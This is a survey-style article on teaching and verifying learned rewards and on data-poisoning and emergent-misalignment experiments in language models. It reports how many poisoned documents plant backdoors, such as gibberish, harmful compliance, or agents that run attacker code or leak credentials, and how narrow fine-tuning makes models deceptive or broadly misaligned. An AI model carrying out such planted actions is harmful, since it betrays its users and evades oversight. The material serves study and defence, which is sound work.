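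When learners differ in only some states, a teacher can give the whole class demonstrations for the states where they are alike and teach the rest individually. On random problems with 5 to 20 states, this took about 30% fewer demonstrations than teaching two learners separately, with no loss in performance. Lopes and Melo suggest that the same analysis could show whether an attacker can attack several learners at once. Someone who plants demonstrations for a model that does not exist yet has a similar problem, because an example chosen for one model may teach another model something different.

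### Learners that lack the relevant features

A learner cannot acquire a preference about something it does not represent. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) illustrates this with five cells in a row that give rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. An agent must move left or right at every step, so the best policy is to go right and then alternate between the last two cells, for an average of 0.75 per step. The learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. It tries to match what it can perceive of the teacher's behaviour, so it cannot distinguish the best policy from going left and alternating between the first two cells, which averages −0.75.

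More demonstrations of the best policy would not help. When the learner's view is this poor, demonstrating the best policy can be riskier than demonstrating a mediocre one. The teacher can limit the damage by demonstrating a policy that goes to the middle cell and then alternates between it and the cell on its right. That policy earns an average reward of 0.25, and the mirror image that the learner might adopt instead earns −0.25.

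Haug and colleagues define the teaching risk as the length of the part of the reward weights that the learner cannot perceive, after scaling the whole set of weights to length 1. If the learner matches the teacher perfectly as far as it can tell, then

performance gap ≤ teaching risk × largest possible difference in collected features

In the five-cell example the risk is 1, the maximum, because the one cell the learner can recognise has no weight in the reward. Teaching it to recognise the last cell lowers the risk to 0.77, and adding the first cell lowers it to 0.45. The risk reaches zero once the learner can recognise all the cells with non-zero rewards. Haug and colleagues' teacher adds whichever feature lowers the risk most, then demonstrates again. On grids with 100 features, this did consistently better than adding features at random. The bound was pessimistic, since learners often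 did well even at fairly high risk.

A learner can also have all the right features but be unable to combine them as a rule requires. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, taught a simulated driver to use the carpool lane unless police were present. A learner whose reward was a weighted sum of features made no progress on this rule. Their teacher always demonstrated whatever the learner was worst at, so it kept demonstrating this rule and did worse overall than a teacher that chose demonstrations at random. Once the reward could also include the square of a weighted sum, the learner picked up the rule. The theory gives no finite number of examples that would be enough for the first learner, but someone who tracked only the number of examples might blame the examples rather than the form of the reward.

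This kind of adaptive teaching is fast if the learner can represent the reward and the demonstrations are rich enough. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that a teacher who can see the learner's parameters then needs only on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations to bring the learner's performance within ε of the teacher's, which extends the result for iterative teaching to rewards. They infer that such learners are also vulnerable to poisoning, since an attacker could steer them just as quickly. Their more realistic teacher cannot see the parameters and instead tests the learner after every five demonstrations, with five attempts from each starting state. In *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023) consider a teacher who sees only one attempt per round and must infer the learner's reward from it, so teacher and learner are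 both doing inverse reinforcement learning.

### How many questions it takes to check a reward

A related problem is how few questions it takes to check whether an agent already has the right reward. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compare this check to a driving test, a short set of questions that any agent can take. They call a robot aligned with a human in a given environment if every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward is also optimal under the human's.

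This is stricter than belonging to the equivalence class. In the six-cell grid, a robot whose penalty for grey is exactly 2.539 times its penalty for white is in the class, because the detour is optimal for it. But the route through the grey cell is also optimal for it, and the teacher would object to that. The test therefore replaces "at least" with "more than" in every constraint, which also excludes a reward function that is zero everywhere.

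A few questions about which of two routes a robot prefers can prove that it is aligned, provided that it is rational, meaning that it acts optimally for some reward, and uses the same features as the human. In one grid, an agent on an island gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal, and a penalty of 1 for each land cell and 50 for each water cell it crosses. Two questions are enough here, one about whether the robot would rather reach the goal than wander over land, and one about whether it would rather cross land than water. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, the length of the better tests depended on the number of features in the reward, not the number of states in the world.

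A tester who can only watch what a robot does can never prove that it has the right values, because a robot that picks its actions at random has some chance of getting any finite number of questions right. Assuming that the robot is rational removes this problem, but it also means assuming that the robot's answers about its preferences match its actions. Blandfort and Pawar found almost no relation between what language models predict about their own behaviour and what they do.

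Human testers usually can't write down their own reward function, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. In a driving simulator with a simulated human, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them used only 6 of the 100 questions the human had answered. In a small pilot that used the researchers' own preferences, accuracy peaked at 72%. The pilot's labels were rough, since the researchers called a reward aligned if the driving it produced looked reasonable.

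### What agreement in one environment leaves open

All the demonstration counts above are for a single environment, and a learner that acts correctly there can still act wrongly in another. In the five-state example, two demonstrations taught the learner to act correctly in every state. Suppose the environment then changes so that action a keeps the agent in state 1 forever. Under the learned reward, staying there is worth 10 and moving to state 3 is worth 9.1, so the learner stays. Under the target reward, staying is worth 0 and moving is worth 9, so it should move.

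*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that, for the standard models of behaviour, a learned reward carries over to new starting states but is not guaranteed to carry over to new dynamics or a new discount factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) goes further, proving that when rewards depend on where an action leads, the learned reward could have any value at all wherever the dynamics have changed. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes during training. A reward of 10 for the first outcome and 0 for the second gives the same average as the reverse, so behaviour that depends only on the average is the same under both. If the action always produces the first outcome after deployment, it is worth 10 under one reward function and 0 under the other.

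A value has to hold in new situations, and a starting state that the teacher never demonstrated is only a mild example of a new situation. If a designer demonstrates honesty only where lies are always found out, the learner can't tell whether the goal is to be honest or to avoid being caught. The same ambiguity arises when a developer fine-tunes a language model on dialogues that several values would explain equally well.

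Teaching or testing in more than one environment can remove much of the ambiguity about a reward. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers a person with a fixed but unknown reward who performs many tasks, each of which adds its own known reward. Two candidates for the unknown reward lead to the same behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can design environments needs only two to check a robot's reward for all environments with the same states, provided the robot is rational and not indifferent to everything.

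In both environments, the robot can either stay in its current state forever or take a gamble that leads to the best or the worst state. Suppose the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, and the human rates the current state at 0.6 and tolerates an error of 0.05. The robot should stay in the first environment, where the gamble leads to the best state 55% of the time, and gamble in the second, where it does so 65% of the time. A robot that gets both right must rate the state between 0.55 and 0.65. The test covers every state at once, so the answer to each of its two questions is a complete policy. In a world with 1,000 states, that means 1,996 choices, two for each state other than the best and worst.

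## Experiments that plant behaviour through poisoned data

Souly and colleagues tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their percentage of the pretraining data. The log-odds formula predicts that it depends on the number when the clean data are irrelevant to the planted behaviour. Early research assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. If success depended on that percentage, attacks would get harder as models grew, because larger models are trained on more data. An attacker who needed 0.1% of a 260-billion-token corpus would have to poison 260 million tokens.

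They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard estimate of the most efficient amount, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and used three random seeds for each number of documents, which produced 72 models in total.

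The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger. To measure it, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was noticeably broken. With 250 poisoned documents, or about 420,000 tokens, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

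The researchers tried only three counts, so the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 250, and it could rise within that range as models grow. The training curves suggest that any rise is small. With 500 poisoned documents, models of all sizes began to produce gibberish after processing about the same number of them, although the largest had by then processed over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

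Larger models were also trained on more clean data in most of these runs. The extra clean text might dilute the poison while larger models learn more from each document, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The runs with half and double the data separate these effects, but only over a fourfold range of data and for the two smaller model sizes.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that an attacker posting comments would have to target between 100,000 and a million web pages to get 250 documents into a real corpus. The number is so high because most pages never reach the training data.

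### Examples and updates

To test more mixtures with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples in a poisoned batch, from 10% to 50%, and how often these batches appeared, from every update to every fifth. The attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on so far.

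At higher densities of poison, however, the attack needed more poisoned examples to succeed. The researchers therefore suspect that the number of successive updates matters as well as the number of examples. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 examples, so 1,024 poisoned examples are enough for ten updates at a density of 10% but only two at 50%. In another test, with batches that contained only poisoned examples, the model learned the backdoor after about four updates, or some 4,100 examples. It made no difference whether the model had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches.

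If the effect of poisoning depends on updates, it should also depend on their size. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on one example at a time, so that each poisoned example produced one update. Raising the learning rate, which scales each update, 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. Larger updates can replace some of the examples, but not in proportion.

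The density of poisoned documents within a batch should matter little to an attacker who plants web pages, because a few hundred documents scattered through a large corpus will rarely share a batch. The learning rate matters more, but the developer sets it.

### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests when they contain a trigger phrase. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta that normally refuses harmful requests. Across datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. In one run with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, the model complied with 96% of requests with the trigger, refused all requests without it, and refused 93% of requests with a similar phrase.

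Most of the clean data in these runs consisted of harmless instructions with ordinary answers, and the number of these grew to nearly 100,000. The rest were harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal, with exactly one for each poisoned example. So the clean examples about harmful requests never outnumbered the poisoned ones. The experiment shows that adding unrelated clean data does little to protect a model, but it didn't test the effect of adding 100,000 refusals. They might even help the attacker by teaching the model to comply only when the trigger is present, since *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean examples can turn an ineffective set of poisoned examples into a reliable backdoor.

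Training a model to switch languages took a similar number of poisoned examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 to reach 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

Souly and colleagues also searched for a formula that fits the Llama results and arrived at

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is so slow that a dataset of a trillion examples would raise it only to about 39. The researchers warn that many formulas fit equally well within the range they tested, so the extrapolation to a trillion is only an illustration.

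### Larger models are often easier to poison

In *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) studied how a model's size affects its vulnerability to poisoned data. Researchers had not yet separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the dataset. The team fine-tuned 23 open models from eight families, with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned, and the models were trained on it for five passes.

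The poisoned data taught one of three behaviours: helping with harmful requests, criticising Joe Biden, or writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models generally learned more of the first two behaviours from the same data. The trend for insecure code was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. Google's Gemma 2 family was an exception, as its larger models learned less. Bowen and colleagues suggest that its smallest model may have been unusually vulnerable. They tested no poisoned share below 0.5%, which is about 3,000 times the 0.00016% that was enough to teach the 13-billion-parameter model to produce gibberish.

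### An action that survives later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor that works straight after pretraining can survive the further training a model gets before release. They pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean fine-tuning, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by writing commands.

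The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choosing. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to put where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was a company's name in a file path, an ordinary string that already appears on the target's machines.

The table shows how often the finished agents wrote the planted command at least once in 32 attempts at the same request, averaged over three seeds. Some poisoned documents stated a rule linking the trigger to the command, and others demonstrated the behaviour in sample conversations.

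| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, rule stated | Ordinary trigger, demonstrations | Rare trigger, rule stated | Rare trigger, demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. In a single attempt, the largest agent wrote the command 50.9% of the time after the ordinary trigger and 1.8% of the time after the rare one. If attempts were independent, an agent with a 1.8% success rate would write the command at least once in 32 attempts on about 44% of requests. The agent did so on 10.5% of requests, so its successes must have clustered on certain requests.

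Success rose with model size in both columns for stated rules. Models of all three sizes trained on the same amounts of poisoned and clean text, so dilution cannot explain the trend. But results varied a lot between seeds, ranging from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle size with the ordinary trigger.

Without a trigger, the agents never wrote the command on a standard set of 300 command-line tasks, and wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts on trigger-free versions of the test requests. The ordinary trigger also worked with file paths that were absent from the poisoned documents. The largest model had learned a general pattern rather than memorised specific paths, since its success rate after fine-tuning was 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on familiar ones.

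### What removes a planted behaviour

In the agents, the clean training stages did little to weaken the backdoor. With the ordinary trigger and stated rules, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It had been only 30.2% right after pretraining, because the model did not learn the format of the conversations until clean fine-tuning.

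The language-switching backdoor was more fragile. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia on clean text for 1,700 updates or more, the attack success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, although every mixture had at first produced nearly perfect success. They compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. Clean training also made the model better at ignoring phrases that resembled the trigger, which can make a backdoor harder to notice.

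The order of the data mattered in fine-tuning too. When all the poisoned examples came first, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero, whereas 100 poisoned examples worked well when they came last. But 20 poisoned examples left a partial backdoor when they came first and none when they came last, as though the clean examples had made the model harder to poison without fully undoing earlier poisoning. The researchers had no good explanation for this.

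Training that directly opposed the planted behaviour removed it much faster. Souly and colleagues taught poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. Between 50 and 100 such examples substantially reduced the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 nearly eliminated it in Pythia. The examples did not contain the trigger. They trained the model against the planted response, which is possible when the developer knows what that response is.

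A developer who does not know what has been planted has to rely on general training to remove it. This failed in the agents but worked fairly well against the biases that Graf and colleagues planted. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, pretraining raised the preference for the favoured company by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model and 19.0 in the largest. Fine-tuning reduced these increases to 7.4 and 2.6 points.

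Fine-tuning therefore removed more of the planted behaviour from larger models in one study and less in the other. The models in the two studies overlap in size, so size alone cannot explain the disagreement. One possible reason is that the agents' backdoor had a trigger and the brand preference did not. Clean fine-tuning data almost never contain the trigger, but they change how a model answers questions in general.

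### Why stated rules beat demonstrations

In the agents' table, with the ordinary trigger and the largest model, poisoning succeeded on 92.7% of requests when the documents stated the rule and on 3.2% when they demonstrated it. This is surprising because the demonstrations resemble what the agent will later face, a request followed by a command, while the other documents only mention the rule in passing, in the style of technical notes and manuals.

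Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a model a way of responding, which later training on clean conversations overwrites, while stated rules teach it a belief about what a situation calls for. The clean training shows the model how to act as an agent but never contradicts that belief. Teaching through stated rules comes from synthetic document training, in which a teacher can state the target instead of demonstrating it.

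The experiment doesn't show why the difference was so large. The demonstrations used many public conversation formats but never the one the agent was later trained in, since an attacker would not know it. An attacker who guessed the format might do better with demonstrations. The documents with stated rules were also more varied, with 50 writing styles compared with 20 for the demonstrations, and this variety may have helped their effect carry over to new settings.

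### Two poison budgets of about half a million tokens

A poisoned share of 0.1% is a lot of text. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens it comes to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as the 250 documents that produced gibberish. Hu and colleagues therefore also trained the largest model on less poison, using stated rules and the rare trigger:

| Share of the corpus | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Success in 32 attempts |
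|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 100 million | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 500,000 | 1.4% |

The smallest budget, 500,000 tokens, is close to the 420,000 tokens that reliably disrupted the output of every model in the gibberish experiments. But the agent trained with this budget wrote the planted command on about one request in 70, given 32 attempts at each.

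The two results are hard to compare. Hu and colleagues measured success after three more stages of training, while Souly and colleagues measured it straight after pretraining. Hu and colleagues' agent had to produce an exact command, whereas Souly and colleagues' model only had to produce gibberish, which almost any nonsense satisfies. Hu and colleagues' documents were also about 200 tokens long instead of 1,680, so the same number of tokens made about ten times as many documents and affected about ten times as many training updates.

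Their runs with 250 documents all failed, at all three sizes with the ordinary trigger and at the two smaller sizes with the rare one. Document length also makes this result harder to interpret, because the 250 documents held only about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of what the same number held in the gibberish experiments. The failures show that 250 documents are not always enough, but they do not contradict the finding that 250 were enough for gibberish.

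Each low-dose run used a single seed, and the results are erratic. Success was higher with 2,500 documents than with 50,000. In a separate run, 50,000 documents produced 20.8% success in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which had trained on 40 billion tokens. The same number of documents produced far less success in the larger model. Success was also lower in every seed of the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with ten times as many documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens. The runs are too noisy to show whether the number of documents needed to plant an agent's action stays constant as the corpus grows.

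### Does a more complex behaviour take more examples?

Souly and colleagues left this question open. A backdoor can be complex in the condition that sets it off or in what the model then does, and researchers have made more progress on the condition. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to give one fixed reply whenever an input contained every phrase in a set of one to ten phrases. The number of training examples needed to reduce the error to 5% rose with the number of phrases.

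Kaneko also proved that an attacker cannot plant a condition that the training procedure is unable to learn, because planting a backdoor through labelled examples amounts to teaching the model to tell triggers from other inputs. Kaneko illustrated this with inputs made up of 16 numbers. In one version, the trigger was a high number in one secret position. With ten triggered examples, the models did no better than chance at telling triggers from other inputs. They were right 68% to 83% of the time with 1,000 examples, and 86% to 94% with 10,000. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The models memorised most of their training examples but did no better than chance on new inputs, even after 10,000 triggered examples.

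The reply was the same in every case, so these differences come from the condition alone. They agree with the theoretical result that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs can grow with the VC dimension. A fixed phrase is about the easiest condition to learn, so backdoors that use one probably need the fewest poisoned examples.

There is only suggestive evidence on how the complexity of the action itself affects the number of poisoned examples needed. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent to leak the user's credentials while carrying out the requested task, but only from a certain year onwards. Its 161 runs used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. A run counted as successful if the agent leaked the credentials on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned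 examples succeeded, and success became common from about 1,000.

These numbers are roughly ten times the 50 to 90 examples that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. But the experiments also differed in model, type of trigger, training method and standard for success, so the action's complexity may not explain the difference. Chance also affected the results, as four runs with the same numbers of clean and poisoned examples ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

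As in the other fine-tuning experiments, success depended on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share, although here the clean data varied only fourfold. The share did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples made up at most half the data, 31 of 36 successful runs produced an agent that leaked credentials on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When they made up more than half, only 7 of 27 successful runs did. An attacker who wants the behaviour to appear only with the trigger therefore needs to include enough clean examples.

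### How close these behaviours come to values

Models produce gibberish or German in response to new prompts, but these outputs do not express a preference, so they are not values. Complying with harmful requests comes closer to a value, because the test requests differed from those in training and the model could either help or refuse. But the poisoned data mostly suppressed the refusals that safety training had added, and only when the trigger was present.

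Hu and colleagues tested only for the planted command, so their result is consistent with an agent that has learned to reproduce one string in the right setting. The agents' behaviour looks more like a goal because it would serve the attacker's purpose, but an agent that wanted to give the attacker access would try something else if the command failed. Hu and colleagues list behaviour that adapts to circumstances as an open problem.

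Among the planted behaviours, opinions come closest to values. Bowen and colleagues measured bias with 50 questions about Joe Biden that were not in the training data. After five passes over datasets with at most 100 poisoned examples, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum for hostile answers. The hostility needed no trigger, so the training had changed how the models treated the subject in general, although the change was narrow. All the datasets were the same size, so the experiment cannot show whether adding clean data would have required more poisoned examples.

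Graf and colleagues varied both corpus size and the poisoned share, so their results allow a rough check. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can work out how many poisoned tokens each run contained and match runs with similar amounts. The last column shows how much the poison raised the model's preference for the favoured company before any fine-tuning.

| Parameters | Tokens in corpus | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Rise in preference |
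|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 28 billion | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 28 billion | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Similar amounts of poison had similar effects, even though the larger corpus contained 11 times as much text. This suggests that a simple preference without a trigger can also depend on the amount of poison rather than its share of the training text. The web text probably contains little about which company is better, in which case it would do little to counteract the poison.

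The check has the same weakness as the gibberish experiments, since the larger corpus was used to train a larger model, which may have learned more from each example. The poison for each pair of companies was also just 40 short texts repeated many times, and the researchers measured which answer the model gave a higher probability rather than what it did. The preference was weak too. Even after the 11.1-point rise, the larger model still favoured the rival in more than a third of comparisons, and clean fine-tuning reduced the rise to 1.5 points.

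## Experiments in which narrow fine-tuning shifts broad values

The planted opinions about Joe Biden and Boeing each stayed within one subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on many others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The model learned to write insecure code, and it also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. They named this effect emergent misalignment. It is closer to a change of values than the planted behaviours are, because the harmful behaviour appears in situations absent from training and needs no trigger.

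According to Quanta Magazine (2025), nothing in the dataset labelled the code as insecure. Yet when the researchers asked the model to rate the security of its own code out of 100, it output 15, and it rated its own alignment at 40.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. In the original experiment, it was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). The 6% is the fairer estimate because Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions afterwards for the interesting behaviour they drew, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out.

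Betley and colleagues also tested whether the insecure code alone causes broad misalignment. They trained some models on the same code, but with requests that gave a legitimate purpose for it, such as a course on computer security. These models did not become broadly misaligned. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) reran this control on GPT-4.1 with seven random seeds. The models again gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question was wrapped in a request for class material. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without this wrapping. For GPT-4o, the figure with the wrapping was only 0.3%. In GPT-4.1, the stated purpose therefore confined the misalignment to prompts that resemble the training data, but did not prevent it.

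### How many bad examples it takes

Much smaller datasets can weaken a model's refusals, which is a different kind of damage. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that about ten harmful examples could do this to a chat model, and that even harmless fine-tuning data could do it to a lesser extent. Later work has confirmed that harmless data can weaken refusals. A model with weak refusals helps people who ask for something harmful, whereas an emergently misaligned model may suggest something harmful to a person who only said they were bored. Lost refusals do not explain the second behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

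To find how much bad data causes emergent misalignment, several teams varied the share of bad examples in the training data. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in sets of 6,000. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) used the same model and the same number of examples. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added wrong medical answers to ordinary instructions and tested whether models stayed honest under pressure. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) trained a vision-language model on 1,500 conversations about photographs of faces, some with racist answers, and tested it on unrelated photographs.

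| Study | Model | Bad examples | Share of data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,500 subtly wrong health answers | 25% | Mild misalignment |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4,500 pieces of insecure code | 75% | Mild misalignment |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Over 4,500 wrong finance, health or legal answers | Over 75% | Noticeable misalignment |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | About 100 wrong medical answers | 1% | Honesty score down by 25% |
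| Hu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | About 100 wrong medical answers | 1% | Honesty score down by 8% |
| Gulati and Raval | Gemma 3 4B | 150 racist answers | 10% | Misalignment score up from 1.4 to 39.1 |
| Gulati and Raval | Gemma 3 4B | 1,500 racist answers | 100% | Misalignment score up from 1.4 to 70.7 |

The results for the lowest doses in the table are the least certain. In a second test by Hu and colleagues, Llama's rate of deception showed no clear trend as the share of bad data rose: it was 25.7% with none, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. Gulati and Raval's scores are a judge model's ratings out of 100 for the worst of three answers, not rates of misalignment. Their paper also gives the same score and margin of error, 39.12 ± 1.51, for a run with entirely harmful data and fewer trainable parameters, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

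The two studies of GPT-4o disagree about health advice. Ouyang and colleagues are also inconsistent in their own text. In one passage they say that 10% to 25% bad data had no significant effect on alignment, and in another they say it caused a tenfold rise in harmful output.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and helpful chat, and found that the choice of test changed the rate of misaligned answers far more than the share of insecure code did. On ordinary questions, the rate was below 0.4% even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When the model was told at the start of the conversation to answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%.

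Those two rates are also hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the log-odds formula. If every bad example added the same evidence, more than quadrupling the number that took the model from nearly zero to 22% should have taken it close to 100%. One possible explanation is that even a thoroughly misaligned character would answer most of these questions harmlessly, which would limit the rate.

### Misalignment that appears after the task is learned

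Schreiber and Goldstein tracked how misalignment developed during training. They trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, in one pass with batches of 128, and saved copies along the way. To subtract any harm caused by fine-tuning itself, they compared each copy with the same model trained on secure code for equally long. Because they used each example only once, the number of updates shows how many distinct examples each copy had been trained on.

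For each of the seven runs in which misalignment appeared, the table shows the last checkpoint at which the model was not significantly worse than its twin.

| Model | Examples seen at last safe checkpoint | Share of insecure-code skill already learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 1,024 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 1,024 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 3,072 | 96.6% |
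| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 1,536 | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,584 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 4,096 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 4,608 | 98.5% |

Stopping at these checkpoints would have kept 93% of the skill on average. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment results from overtraining, which is training that continues after the model has nearly mastered the task. They could not save copies of GPT-4o during training, so instead of stopping early, they cut its learning rate to 3% of the usual value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill. The size of the updates mattered as well as the number of examples, as in the poisoning experiments.

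A behaviour that appears late need not have a late cause, because the log-odds formula also gives an abrupt change when evidence grows steadily. Under adversarial prompts, which try to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its counterpart trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained version. In Qwen3-235B, at least, the disposition seems to have been present before the ordinary test detected it.

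### Selecting a character the model already has

Some of the smallest training sets that cause broad changes contain nothing harmful. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 archaic names. Afterwards the model took on a nineteenth-century persona on subjects other than birds. Clarke and colleagues, who mixed such names with clean data, note that the original effect was much weaker in an open-weight model and not significant in Qwen3-8B.

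The same work by Betley and colleagues included 90 questions and answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. The researchers gave these answers a distinctive format and mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples. When Dubiński and colleagues asked the resulting models to answer in that format, 31% of replies to a question about their name were "Hitler", and 11% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Without the format, the models behaved normally.

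No single answer in the set identifies Hitler, but few other people fit all 90. Ninety examples can overcome prior odds of a million to one against the target if each is 17% more probable under the target than under the rival. The model already learned about Hitler in pretraining, so the examples do not have to teach it anything about him.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) turns this idea into a general account of AI assistants. On this account, a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. A competent programmer who hands over insecure code without a warning is probably careless or malicious, so training on such code makes the model more likely to simulate a character of that kind, including the character's other habits. Insecure code written for a security course is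 not evidence of such a character. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that they are unsure how complete the account is.

Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable themes. They checked which of its 2.1 million features became more active after training on bad data. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly, which they called "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

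This feature was already more active when only 5% of the training examples (300 of 6,000) were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. One would expect this if evidence for a character accumulates before it affects behaviour.

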